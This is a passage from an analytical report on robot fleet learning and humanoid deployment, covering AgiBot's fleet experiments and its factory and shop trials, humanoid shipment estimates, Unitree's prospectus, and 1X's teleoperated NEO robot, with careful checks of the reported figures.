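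This counters the bias of loops that keep only successes. Yu and colleagues tested how much the search matters with 16 robots on phone packaging. The policy started at 79.2% and reached 86.7% with the full method. Training equally on all its own successes, without the search, lowered it from 79.2% to 64.2%.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Leaving out the extra second before and after each match cut the success rate to 57.5%. Four of the six altered versions the researchers tried scored below the starting policy.

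The researchers trained a separate policy for each of five tabletop tasks on two-armed AgiBot G2 robots. They tested each policy 120 times, 60 on each of two G2 robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Starting policy | After fleet learning | People using remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Fold a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
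| Plug in a charger and unplug a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Screw a stool together | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Pack a phone and accessories in a box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

The flower result is only one more success in 120 trials, which is no real improvement. The other gains are large. Tests on two other robots show that the policies hadn't just learned the quirks of the robots they were trained on, though both test robots were of the same model.

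The last column shows a limit of Karol Hausman's argument from teleoperation. A person's failure to do a task by remote control doesn't prove that the hardware is inadequate, because these policies did better than the people on the same type of robot. On phone packaging, one operator succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and two others in 19 of 20, so a company that tested its robot hand with the wrong operator could wrongly blame the hand.

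RECAP scored only 75.0% on phone packaging in this comparison, but the researchers ran only one round of it.

### More robots or just more data

Yu and colleagues also trained the phone-packaging policy with fleets of different sizes, each time starting from the same initial policy, which had a success rate of 79.2%.

| Robots in training | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
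| Success rate | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

Small fleets made the policy worse. The researchers suggest that a few robots may not record enough varied successes, so the search finds no good match for many of the failures. Most of the gain had appeared by 32 robots. Going from 64 robots to 96 added four successes in 120 trials, which could easily be chance, although the steady rise across the table makes a real benefit plausible.

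The table doesn't show whether 96 robots are better than 16 robots working six times as long. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so a fleet twice as large also supplied twice as much data. A fair test would keep total robot-hours constant and vary only the number of robots, which none of the three experiments did. *Learning While Deploying* used only one fleet size, and SOP's larger fleets also collected more data in their three hours.

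Some results suggest that variety between robots helps. When Yu and colleagues trained the stool policy with corrections from a single robot, its success rate on the two test robots fell from 63.3% to 1.7%. With corrections from four robots, it rose to 80.0%. The single-robot policy had probably adapted to that robot's calibration and one operator's habits, and more hours on the same robot might not have fixed this. Even in the 96-robot run, two robots succeeded in most attempts and two others failed in most.

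Adding robots can also make a policy worse when people have to correct the robots. The same stool policy did worse with corrections from 16 robots (63.3%) than from eight (80.0%). Yu and colleagues think the operators may have been unable to watch 16 robots properly, though the data also changed in other ways.

Larger fleets saved time. The 96 robots worked about 660 robot-hours in one day, excluding a lunch break. The same work would have taken 16 robots six days.

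### A fault every 22 minutes

The more robots a fleet has, the more often one of them breaks down. During the 96-robot run, the researchers logged 30 faults on 22 robots. Nineteen began in the computers or the network, for example when a computer ran out of memory. Nine were hardware faults in a chassis, joint, battery or sensor, and in two cases the robot wasn't ready. Some faults hit several robots at once, so the researchers counted the 30 faults as 19 separate events, or one every 22 minutes on average.

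The fleet lost only 8.3 robot-hours to these faults, or 1.3% of the total, because the software restarted each failed part separately. Every robot has its own control program, while shared programs in the cloud compute the movements and train the policy. If a robot's program crashes, the system restarts it while the other robots keep working, and that robot loses at most its current attempt. A crash in a training program could erase hours of learning, so these programs regularly save their state and resume from the latest copy.

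After one of its programs restarts, a robot could act on an outdated command. Suppose a program crashes while waiting for the cloud to respond to a camera image. By the time the response arrives, a new program is running and an operator may have rearranged the table. If the robot carried out the old command, its movement would be based on the old scene. The recording would also pair the movement with the wrong image, and the mistake would enter the training data without any error message. The system therefore gives each program its own ID, and a new program discards any response meant for an earlier one.

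A simple formula shows why this matters more as fleets grow. If every fault stopped the whole fleet for a restart, the share of time left for learning would be:

```
share  =  1 / (1 + robots × faults per robot-hour × restart time in hours)

   96 robots, 10-minute restart:  1 / (1 +    96 × 0.0288 × 1/6)  ≈  68%
1,024 robots, 10-minute restart:  1 / (1 + 1,024 × 0.0288 × 1/6)  ≈  17%
```

With separate restarts, the expected loss stays at about 1.3% for any fleet size, as long as each robot fails at the same rate. The researchers estimated this from the day's log and didn't run a fleet with full restarts. They also replayed the log as if each update had to wait for every robot to finish an attempt. The fleet would then have collected a third as many attempts, mainly because robots work and pause for different lengths of time.

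The log also contains the kind of reliability figures that Figure hasn't published for its robots at BMW. The robots had nine hardware faults in 660 robot-hours, or about one every 73 hours. At that rate, a robot working ten-hour shifts would have one about every seven shifts. Half of the hardware faults lasted eight minutes or less, but the longest lasted 72 minutes. Operators still had to repair joints, since restarting a program doesn't fix them. The log covers one day, which is too short to reveal slow wear.

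### Labels, resets and lunch

Faults caused little of the robots' idle time. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at once. Many of the others were waiting for a person to reset the table, which in phone packaging means emptying the box and putting its contents back where they belong.

An attempt typically lasted 3.2 minutes, and a new one began about every 4.1 minutes, which left 0.9 minutes between attempts. The fleet finished 24 attempts a minute. If each waiting robot needed one person, the resets would have kept about 22 people busy all day. The whole fleet lost 96 robot-hours when it stopped for the operators' one-hour lunch, more than 11 times as many as it lost to all the faults.

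People also had to judge every attempt and watch for danger. In SOP and *Learning While Deploying*, they took over from the robots as well. SOP's output per hour excludes the time people spent on resets, so it overstates what a customer would get.

Collective Experience Learning also needed a lot of expert work before the robots could learn alone. After training on demonstrations, the phone-packaging policy succeeded in only 1.7% of trials. Human corrections raised this to 79.2%, using 978 recorded attempts in which people controlled the robot 58% of the time. The fleet's own experience added only the last 19 percentage points. That gain was probably the most valuable to a customer, since it cut the failure rate from about one in five to one in 60.

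Some of this work may soon not need people. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* automates both the resets and the checks for success, while AI coding agents propose changes to the training method and test them on real robots. Its tasks include inserting pins and cutting cable ties. NVIDIA reports a 99% success rate, but this is pass@8, which normally counts a task as solved if any of eight tries works. A robot that succeeded in only 44% of independent tries would reach that score. Resets may also be much harder to automate for a task like phone packaging, because the robot would have to unpack the box as carefully as it packed it.

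In all three experiments, the researchers chose the tasks beforehand and kept the robots' design the same. They started from Physical Intelligence's π0 or π0.5, so AgiBot could run the loop without developing its own base model. SOP and *Learning While Deploying* used only the G1, and Collective Experience Learning used only the G2, so the results don't show how much of the learning would carry over to a new gripper or camera. The 96-robot log records which joints, batteries and sensors failed. Engineers could use it to improve the G2, but the researchers used it only to evaluate the training system.

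## AgiBot's robots on a tablet production line

In the fleet experiments, operators spent much of the day resetting tables. On a production line, no one has to do this, because each product moves on and the next one arrives. AgiBot, which makes its own robots, models and data-collection tools, has put its two-armed G2 robots on a tablet production line in Nanchang, in south-eastern China. The factory belongs to Longcheer Technology, which designs and builds devices for clients including Xiaomi, Samsung and Lenovo.

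### Loading the test stations

The G2 has a torso and two arms on a wheeled base. It picks a tablet off the conveyor, carries it to a test station and sets it in a holder, where the tablet has to be within about a millimetre of the right position. After the test, the robot removes the tablet and puts it with the good or defective ones.

Conventional automation can do this job, but it usually needs fixtures made for one product, and electronics factories change products often. AgiBot (2026) says the G2 needs no custom tooling and can work on a line that mixes several tablet models. The announcement doesn't include the time the robots take to switch to a new model, which is the figure that would best support using them instead of conventional automation.

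The work began as a learning pilot, announced in November 2025, a month after AgiBot launched the G2. According to The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025), the robots practised on the real equipment and could learn a new skill in tens of minutes. They mostly learned to handle variation, such as parts slightly out of position or slightly different in size. AgiBot claimed that the robots completed 100% of their tasks over extended operation, but did not report the number of attempts.

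The company described the pilot both as running on an active line and as "near-production conditions". Zhang (2026) reports in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* that the robots started on a secondary line only in December and joined the main line in March, so the second description seems more accurate.

AgiBot's Yao Maoqing told 申 that demonstrations weren't enough. He said a policy that only imitates people rarely stays above 99% success or keeps up the required pace. On a line that tests 3,000 tablets a shift, a 99% success rate means 30 failures. Yao also said 100 robots can learn in minutes what once took a single robot days. Three days divided by 100 is 43 minutes, so this would need almost perfect scaling. The 96 robots that learned to pack phones took a whole working day.

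In addition to having the robots practice on site, AgiBot and Longcheer engineers found and fixed about 60 problems between December and the end of June. Some needed a remedy other than more reinforcement learning, such as false sensor readings that led to collisions and commands lost because the robots and the factory's machines used mismatched communication protocols.

Although AgiBot makes the robot, the model and the data tools itself, it still had to improve the production line of a supplier that makes a key G2 component. It stationed a quality engineer there for more than three months, and the share of parts that passed inspection the first time rose from under 60% to over 95%.

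### Two accounts of six days in June

From 23 to 28 June 2026, AgiBot streamed the robots' work live. Zhang reports that the robots worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., following the factory's schedule, and handled more than 17,000 tablets with a success rate of 99.99%. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), which reprints a China Daily article, describes eight robots working around the clock with a success rate of 100%.

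| | AgiBot, April | Zhang, June | Shanghai government, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Over 140 in total | 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. for six days | Round the clock for six days |
| Output | About 3,000 tablets a shift, up to 310 an hour | More than 17,000 tablets | Not given |
| Success rate | Over 99% | 99.99% | 100% at telling good tablets from defective ones |
| Downtime | Under 4% | One fault, about two minutes | Not given |

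The two success rates probably measure different things. The 100% is for sorting good tablets from defective ones, which is easy once the test equipment has produced a result. The 99.99% seems to be for the whole job of moving tablets in and out.

The hours are harder to reconcile, but the output favours Zhang's version:

```
11-hour shifts:      17,000 / (6 × 11)  ≈  258 tablets an hour
round the clock:     17,000 / (6 × 24)  ≈  118 tablets an hour
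AgiBot's April rate:  3,000 / 11        ≈  273 tablets an hour
```

At the April rate, assuming the same 11-hour shift, six days of nonstop work would have produced about 39,000 tablets. The robots may have kept running at night without tablets to test, or "24/7" may be loose wording. The phrase may also have come from another site, since Yao told 申 in July that AgiBot's robots work around the clock for paying customers in some factories.

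A 99.99% success rate over 17,000 tablets means one or two failures, and an incident Zhang describes may account for all of them. Early in the test, a robot lost communication with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. The success rate briefly fell to about 99.96%, which matches one failure in roughly 2,500 tablets or two in 5,000.

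This is strong evidence that the robots handle tablets reliably. Even if two tablets failed, the true failure rate is unlikely to be worse than about one in 2,700, or roughly one a shift, assuming failures are independent. Figure's target at BMW allowed four bad loads a shift. AgiBot and Longcheer did the counting themselves, but anyone could watch, which makes a long stoppage harder to hide.

The success rate is measured per tablet, though, so a robot breakdown doesn't lower it unless a tablet is spoiled. In the 96-robot experiment, which also used G2s, hardware faults occurred about once every 73 robot-hours. At that rate, eight robots working six 11-hour shifts, or 528 robot-hours, would have about seven faults. The factory's robots may be more reliable than those in the experiment, or other robots may have covered for the ones that broke down.

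Longcheer loses far more output to downtime than to mishandled tablets. A 4% loss on a 3,000-tablet shift is about 120 tablets, whereas the June failure rate would spoil one tablet every three to six shifts. The downtime figure is based on only 140 hours, which one robot would log in 13 shifts and several robots would log in less time.

AgiBot's speed figures also don't quite match. An operation takes 19 to 20 seconds, so a robot that moves one tablet at a time could handle at most about 190 an hour. The figure of 310 an hour must come from several robots or from handling more than one tablet at once. In June, the eight robots averaged about 32 tablets an hour each, or one every 112 seconds. They may have spent most of their time waiting for tests to finish, or some may have been standing by as replacements.

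Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, said after the livestream that matching the pace of human workers at very high reliability was still the key problem to solve. He added that a line involves dozens of workers, so one broken robot can hold up all of them. Slowness would matter less if the robots worked all night. A robot at half a person's speed could match an 11-hour shift in 22 hours, but only if the line kept supplying tablets overnight.

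### From four months to two weeks

AgiBot has published four very different figures for how long it takes to get started.

| Time | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Tens of minutes | Training one new skill on the robot |
| 36 hours | Connecting the robots to the production line |
| One to two weeks | Some later installations |
| Three to four months | A first installation |

The figures can all be true because training is a small part of an installation. The 36 hours can't include the months on the secondary line, when engineers were still finding collisions and lost commands.

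Yao credits the drop from months to weeks to better tools. He said some repeat projects took only one or two weeks after AgiBot turned its deployment software and its system for running the robots into finished products. The company now trains outside developers to maintain the systems and offers them a platform, Genie Studio Agent, for building their own applications. Yao wants customers to be able to use a robot straight away, as they would a new car.

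Tools are only one possible explanation. The Shanghai government's article gives the same times for "workstations", and a second station beside the first benefits from most of the 60 repairs without any new software, because the test equipment, holders and communication protocols are already familiar. A station in another company's factory would benefit from fewer of the repairs, and a new task from fewer still. Li said in June that engineers still had to train the model for every new application.

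This difference determines how fast AgiBot can grow. An engineering team that needs four months per site can finish three sites a year, but the same team could finish 26 to 52 if each took one to two weeks. AgiBot planned to have 100 robots deployed by the third quarter of 2026, which is a modest goal if most of them repeat a known job but an ambitious one if each job is new.

Luo Jianlan's test of a data flywheel is how much new data each site needs, and set-up time is only a rough proxy for that. A team could get faster because the model needs less data or because its engineers have become better at troubleshooting. To separate the two, AgiBot would have to report robot-hours of training and engineer-hours separately for each site. A still better test would be to give the tools to an outside partner and see whether it also finishes in two weeks.

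### The computer beside the line

In AgiBot's system, the robots do the physical work, nearby computers run the model and distribute updated versions of it, and a data centre collects the recordings and trains the model. The nearby computers currently make 10 to 20 decisions a second using models with under 10 billion parameters. Yao warned that models with tens of billions of parameters would be too large for these computers.

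The memory problem is easy to calculate. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes:

```
10 billion parameters × 2 bytes    =   20 gigabytes
50 billion parameters × 2 bytes    =  100 gigabytes
50 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes  =   25 gigabytes
```

Yao has in mind a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parameters for each input. This reduces computation, but the computer still has to keep all the parameters accessible.

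The last line of the calculation shows the usual solution, quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. Sri Elaprolu, who leads a frontier AI team at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, described it as a necessary step before putting a tested model on a device, according to 智东西's *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开！自研AI芯片被世界模型用上，超百万台机器人部署经验开放* (2026). A compressed model can behave a little differently from the original, so developers need to repeat the trials with the version the robot will use.

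Decision speed affects precision. Suppose a gripper approaches the holder at 2 centimetres a second. At 20 decisions a second it travels 1 millimetre between decisions, about the whole tolerance of the task. At two decisions a second it travels a centimetre. Between decisions, faster controllers keep the arm on its planned path, but they may not detect that the tablet has slipped. With only two decisions a second, the robot would have to approach more slowly, and it already has trouble matching people's pace.

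Running a large model in a distant data centre would avoid the memory limit but make the line depend on a network connection. 智东西 notes that real-time motion control and safety responses need computing on the robot itself. Longcheer's engineers have already had trouble with commands being lost inside the building.

A better model could lengthen the set-up times that AgiBot has worked to shorten. The company plans a successor called GO-3, which will predict how a scene will change as well as choose actions. If GO-3 is too big for the current computers, AgiBot will have to refit every existing site or keep the older model running there. Data from sites that kept the older model would still be useful for training, but the robots there would benefit less from it.

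### A day in a convenience store

AgiBot also tested the G2 in a shop, where no conveyor brings the next task. It put six of the robots in a working convenience store in Shanghai from 10 a.m. on 2 November 2026 until 10 a.m. the next day, and streamed the test live. In People's Daily Online's *エンボディドAIロボットが上海のコンビニで「試験勤務」* (2026), AgiBot's Ren Guanghui said that a shop is more open than a factory, with more products, customers who want different things, and various tools. To sell a steamed bun, for example, the robot has to grip it with tongs, open a paper bag and put the bun inside.

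People also deliberately made the job harder by mixing ordinary and sugar-free cola, moving the chewing gum, blocking the aisles with boxes and shaking a container while a robot was reaching into it.

AgiBot's total was 1,730 tasks, which Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, breaks down as follows:

| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting or serving customers | 683 |
| Fetching or delivering products | 369 |
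| Restocking or checking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 128 |
| Preparing breakfast orders | 126 |

Greeting and serving make up almost 40% of the total, and Łysoń finds them hard to compare with picking things up. Without them, the average is one task per robot every eight minutes. This average is a poor measure of speed because a robot can't make sales when a shop is empty, such as at 4 a.m.

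Four of the six robots passed AgiBot's own assessment. According to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026), the robot patrolling the shelves was not proactive enough in checking and restocking them, and fell behind sales. The cleaning robot came across a full bin during the night, left its route and ended up outside the shop.

Both robots failed mainly at deciding what to do next, which the Longcheer robots rarely have to do. More practice at gripping wouldn't have helped either of them. AgiBot's Genie Master software, which coordinates the robots, also records successes and failures for later training, but the robots may encounter only one full bin during a night in one shop. Learning to handle such rare events probably takes many shops, which is a good reason to deploy robots before they are ready if somebody can tolerate their mistakes.

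Łysoń points out that AgiBot did not provide full, independently checked figures on human interventions, downtime or the cost of each task. TechSpot adds that the test report doesn't mention whether the robots needed charging breaks. They probably did, since Ren said his team was looking into automatic battery changes so that robots could work continuously. In July 2026, the Chinese retailer Hongqi Chain gave up a robotic sales system it had been developing since 2025. It had made some progress but concluded that the system wasn't ready for mass use and that further investment made little economic sense.

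### When the robot maker owns the workplace

AgiBot has to negotiate with Longcheer for access to a production line, while Amazon can test its robots in its own warehouses. In December 2026, Amazon also unveiled FAR-1, a multimodal model for robotics. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026), FAR-1 outperformed GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on certain visual tasks in Amazon's own evaluations.

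Good vision is useful in a warehouse, but it doesn't show that a robot can handle what it sees. Astra, for example, was much better at placing blocks than at fitting jigsaw pieces. The visual scores are therefore weak evidence of how well FAR-1 would work with a robot arm.

Amazon has deployed a million robots, and AWS is turning what Amazon learned from them into services for other companies. Customers can store recordings from their robots, train a policy on them, test it in simulation, send it to the robots and collect new recordings. Elaprolu doesn't expect these services to remove the work at each site. He said a developer of hotel robots may still have to adapt even a frontier model to the inside of the hotel.

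A robot may not stay in use even when its developer owns the workplace, because a company that is its own customer can end a trial quickly without breaking a contract. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, which Amazon introduced in October 2025. By 25 February 2026, Amazon had added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology. AgiBot needed about the same four months to get its first robots onto Longcheer's main line.

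Most of Amazon's million robots move shelves and packages through buildings arranged for them, according to btw.media's *Amazon robotics at one million machines*. Picking single items is harder, and Amazon limits which items robots attempt and hands difficult ones to people. In a trial of its Vulcan Pick robot, 90.9% of extraction attempts succeeded, but that figure excludes requests that the software postponed during planning, which somebody still had to pick. Out of all 6,561 requests, the robot extracted 4,690 items, or about 71.5%.

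At Longcheer, the stricter count would divide the number of tablets that robots tested successfully by the number that arrived at their stations, including any that workers tested while a robot was down. This would combine the 99.99% success rate and the 4% downtime into one figure, which would be about 96% if the robots were down for the full 4% and workers covered for them.

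## Humanoid robots sold ahead of their software

AgiBot, which made the eight robots in Longcheer's livestream, shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Most humanoids go to stages, laboratories, reception areas and data-collection centres, where few of them need to place objects to within a millimetre. Makers can therefore sell thousands of robots before any model can control them well enough for factory work. Whether those sales help to produce such a model depends on who buys the robots and what the maker gets back from them.

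### How many humanoids, and what for

Counterpoint estimates that more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026, bringing its nine-month total above 38,000 (DIGITIMES, *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊*, 2026). Estimates for the first half of the year vary widely. Counterpoint's is over 22,000, a rival estimate is about 19,100 (TechNode, *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments*, 2026), and the market researcher IDC's is nearly 25,000 (Yicai, 2026). An alliance of Chinese companies claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports more than 40,000, a figure from another Chinese industry body.

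Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions of a humanoid. Unitree leaves two-armed wheeled robots out of its total, and the same rule would exclude AgiBot's G2. Industry bodies also have an interest in reporting high totals. Every count shows real growth, but the counts aren't reliable enough to support conclusions based on differences of a few thousand robots.

Counterpoint Research also breaks the robots down by use. Its 2025 figures, from *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots*, are shares of revenue, while its 2026 figures are shares of robots shipped, so comparing the two columns doesn't show a trend.

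| Use | Revenue, 2025 | Robots shipped, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, data production and research | At least 48% | Over 60% |
| Service and guidance, such as reception | 15% | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 17% | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 6% | 5% |

Entertainment brought in 26% of the 2025 revenue and data production 22%. IDC (2026) similarly reports that more than 85% of humanoids that year went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. It puts the combined share of research and education, performances and government data-collection centres at 69% in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025.

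In TechNode's figures, "industrial and commercial" uses exceed 70%, while Counterpoint's shares for factories, warehouses and service jobs add up to only about 37%. TechNode's figure probably includes robots rented out for dancing and other paid performances, which are commercial but aren't factory work.

In the third quarter, most of the growth in humanoid robot shipments came from shops, theme parks and public transport, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Such demand can quickly change how manufacturers rank. Counterpoint's market shares imply that the Chinese maker UBTech shipped just under 1,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and about 3,200 in the third quarter alone, helped by a new series of lifelike robots that deal with visitors. AgiBot could have nearly 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end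 of the year.

Ethan Qi of Counterpoint says that factories and warehouses are still mostly running trials of humanoid robots. Speed is one reason. According to MERICS's *UBTech*, the company said in January 2026 that its industrial robot, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker.

### Unitree's profits and its missing general model

Unitree, based in Hangzhou, has grown quickly by selling hardware. According to its draft prospectus (May 2026), its 2025 revenue was 1.7 billion yuan, more than ten times the 2023 figure. Humanoids brought in 868 million yuan, up from 3 million two years earlier, and most of the rest came from four-legged robots. It shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, so the average price was at most about 158,000 yuan, or $23,000. Excluding one-off items, it made a profit of 591 million yuan, while most companies in the field rely on investors'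 money.

Chinese developers often divide a robot's software into a "cerebellum", which controls movement, and a "brain", which understands a scene and decides what to do. Unitree sells its robots with its own cerebellum, and some models, including the G1, also contain a fairly mature language model. But the company has told investors that between 2023 and 2025 it did not put its own general robot model into its products on any large scale. It says it also did not collect much real-world data or train many robots in factories, because the industry hadn't settled on a technical approach. In its own factory, Unitree is testing a model that can assemble joint motors.

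Companies seldom say such things in advertisements, but a prospectus must disclose risks, so this is some of the most reliable evidence available about a humanoid maker's software.

According to its prospectus, Unitree plans to spend 2.02 billion yuan from its share sale on AI models for its robots, about 14 times its entire research spending in 2025. The offering in August 2026 was expected to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), so there should be enough money. Physical Intelligence chose the opposite order, developing the intelligence first and leaving the product for later. Selling robots first meant that customers paid for Unitree's early years, but the company risks starting to collect handling data years after its competitors.

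### Why a good dancer may drop a cup

In February 2026, two dozen Unitree G1 robots performed martial arts on Chinese state television's Spring Festival gala, with somersaults and vaults over tables. The difficult routine showed that the robots' motors, joints and balance control are excellent, but it gave little evidence of whether they could pick up a paper cup.

Developers can train most of a dance in simulation. They give the policy a reference movement, often taken from a human dancer, and reward it for following the movement without falling. Thousands of simulated robots practise at once, each with slightly different floor friction, body weight and motor strength, so the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions that should include the real ones. The robot relies mostly on readings of its own joint positions and motion, which a simulator reproduces well. Developers also know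 the robot's body in advance, and the stage is fairly predictable.

Friction shows why the same trick is less effective for hands. A foot doesn't slip as long as its sideways push, divided by its downward push, stays below the friction of the floor. A policy that keeps this ratio under 0.4 is safe on every floor with a friction of 0.4 or more, so one cautious way of moving works almost everywhere. A cup that weighs 300 grams, held between two fingers, is less forgiving:

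```
grip needed per finger  =  weight / (2 × friction)

slippery cup (0.2):   2.9 newtons / 0.4  ≈  7.4 newtons
rough cup (0.8):      2.9 newtons / 1.6  ≈  1.8 newtons
```

If the cup crumples at 5 newtons, a grip strong enough to hold the slippery cup would crush the rough one, so no single force works for both. The robot has to sense the cup beginning to slip and respond. A simulator then has to reproduce soft fingertips, bending cardboard and noisy touch sensors as well as rigid feet on a floor, and realistic images if the policy relies on cameras.

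Handling objects is harder to simulate than body control, but it can be done, as Mu Yao's simulated screw threads and OpenAI's Rubik's cube showed. But OpenAI's engineers knew the exact shape and weight of a single cube, while a shop has thousands of products. Figure accordingly uses simulation for body control and videos of people for household chores.

Dancing also tolerates larger errors than grasping does. An audience won't notice if a dancing robot's arm is two centimetres off, but a gripper with the same error will miss the cup.

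### What comes back to the maker

Most buyers of humanoid robots don't use them for the tasks that the makers want the robots to learn, whereas Tesla's customers drive their cars, which is the task that Tesla wants its software to learn.

| Buyer's use | What the recordings could teach | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Balance, falls, wear in the legs | Almost everything about hands |
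| Research | Whatever the laboratory studies | Often the recordings themselves, which belong to the laboratory |
| Reception and guiding | Speech, crowds, finding the way | Most contact with objects |
| Shop or pharmacy | Picking varied products, with rare events | Heavy or very precise work |
| Factory trial | Precise handling at production speed | Variety |

If each of the 5,500 humanoids that Unitree shipped in 2025 handled objects for an hour a day and uploaded the recordings, Unitree would receive about 2 million hours a year, four times what Generalist used to train GEN-1. Dance recordings from the same robots would be of very little use for training a model like that. Customers would also have to agree to share their recordings. More than 40% of Unitree's sales are outside China, and a foreign laboratory may well refuse to send video of its rooms to a Chinese company.

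Unitree publishes the software for collecting data, training models and controlling its robots, in the hope that developers will improve it. When a university publishes a paper or code for a method it developed on a G1, Unitree can learn from it, but so can competitors.

Shops are more promising. Galbot's robots pick medicines for the delivery company Meituan, a project that had moved from trial to regular operation by the third quarter, and Counterpoint describes unmanned pharmacies and other shops as vital for gathering training data. Galbot shipped only about 1,100 humanoids in the first half of the year, but a company may learn more about handling objects from a few hundred robots that pick medicines all day than from several thousand that dance.

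### Data centres as customers

Data-collection centres do want handling data. They fill halls with robots and pay people to control them remotely, making the robots fold clothes, stack boxes or wipe tables. Local governments fund many of these centres in China, and IDC says they are still an important destination for new robots. Leju Robotics, the fifth-largest maker in the first half of 2026, has robots in several.

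Critics call this demand circular. Public money buys robots to record data that are supposed to make robots good enough to sell, and meanwhile the makers report the purchases as sales. If the next buyer is another data-collection centre, the industry can grow for years without its robots doing any work that people need.

The circle is harmless if it eventually ends with an outside customer, and a rough calculation shows how long it can last. Suppose the industry wanted 10 million usable hours in one year, all from teleoperated robots. Suppose also that each robot records for 2,000 hours and 40% of that is usable, in line with what Lian He of Lightwheel said about skilled workers.

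```
usable hours per robot   =  2,000 × 0.4         =  800 a year
robots needed            =  10,000,000 / 800    =  12,500
```

That is less than one quarter's shipments at the current rate, and the centres could reuse the same robots the following year. Most companies also expect to get the bulk of their hours of data from people without robots. Demand from data collection can therefore support a burst of orders but not a growing industry.

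A centre's value also depends on whether its robots match the ones developers use. Recordings made on one brand of robot mainly help developers who use that brand, because mixing brands takes the kind of conversion XYZ Embodied AI had to build. A government judging whether its centre was worth the money should ask how many of the recorded hours have been used for training and whether any developer would pay for more, because almost any centre would look successful if judged by robots installed or hours recorded.

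In November 2025, Li Chao, a spokesperson for China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country had more than 150 humanoid companies and warned that a flood of very similar products could squeeze out research. Unitree tells investors that a fall in short-term demand, such as for robot rentals, could push makers into a price war, and that consumers don't yet have a pressing need for humanoids. Its revenue growth slowed from 333% in 2025 to 68% in the first quarter of 2026, and its adjusted profit for the quarter fell by 53% because it spent more on research and marketing.

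Stock market investors were more excitable. Unitree was worth about 61 billion yuan at its offer price. According to a Yicai headline on 27 August, little more than two weeks after subscriptions opened, its value had dropped by almost 200 billion, so its peak value must have been more than three times that at the offer price. That is a sign of a bubble in the shares, which can burst without much harm to the robots.

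### The case for selling early

Makers can reasonably reply that selling more robots makes the hardware cheaper and better and puts it in the hands of people who will write the missing software.

There is good evidence that Unitree's costs have fallen. The company sold its Go1 four-legged robot for 16,000 yuan in 2021 and its successor, the Go2, for just under 10,000 yuan in 2023. Its gross margin rose from 44% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Some of that increase may come from selling more humanoids, but Unitree could hardly have cut prices and widened its margins together if its costs weren't falling.

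Selling many robots should also expose wear, but only in the parts that customers use. Engineers will find weak knees and ankles in thousands of dancing robots but learn little about fingers, which gave Tesla so much trouble. Unitree concedes in its prospectus that nobody has tested the endurance of humanoids on a large scale.

The argument about researchers is the strongest. A laboratory that once had to build its own humanoid can now buy one for the price of a car, and another laboratory can repeat its experiments on the same hardware. Cheap production also helps the makers' own research. AgiBot could use 96 identical G2s in a single experiment because it had a factory that made them. Early sales can therefore speed up the development loop even if customers' robots send back no recordings.

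Companies can make these sales without exaggerating what their robots can do. A theme park that wants a robot to wave at children gets what it pays for. But investors and local governments are misled if they take shipment figures as evidence that robots are ready for factories.

### NEO and the person behind it

A maker can also sell a robot for work its model can't yet do and have people control it remotely for that work. In October 2025, 1X, a California company with Norwegian roots, began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, at $20,000 or $499 a month. It promised the first deliveries in the United States for 2026. When NEO meets a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely. When 1X demonstrated NEO to Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* at the time, a person controlled the robot throughout.

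NEO's sales are still small for the industry. 1X wasn't among Counterpoint's five largest makers in the third quarter of 2026, and the fifth had a 5% share, so 1X must have shipped fewer than about 800 humanoids that quarter.

Remote control in homes could produce excellent data because the operator works in a real kitchen, on the actual robot, and takes over where the policy fails. This resembles DAgger, except that the expert does the whole chore instead of correcting single actions. Figure had to rent 30 homes to test its robots in unfamiliar places, but each new NEO customer provides another home.

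The same arrangement can hide a lagging model from customers and investors. Suppose that operators complete 98% of chores and the model completes 50%:

```
operators do 90% of chores:   0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 50%  ≈  93% completed
operators do 50% of chores:   0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 50%  =  74% completed
```

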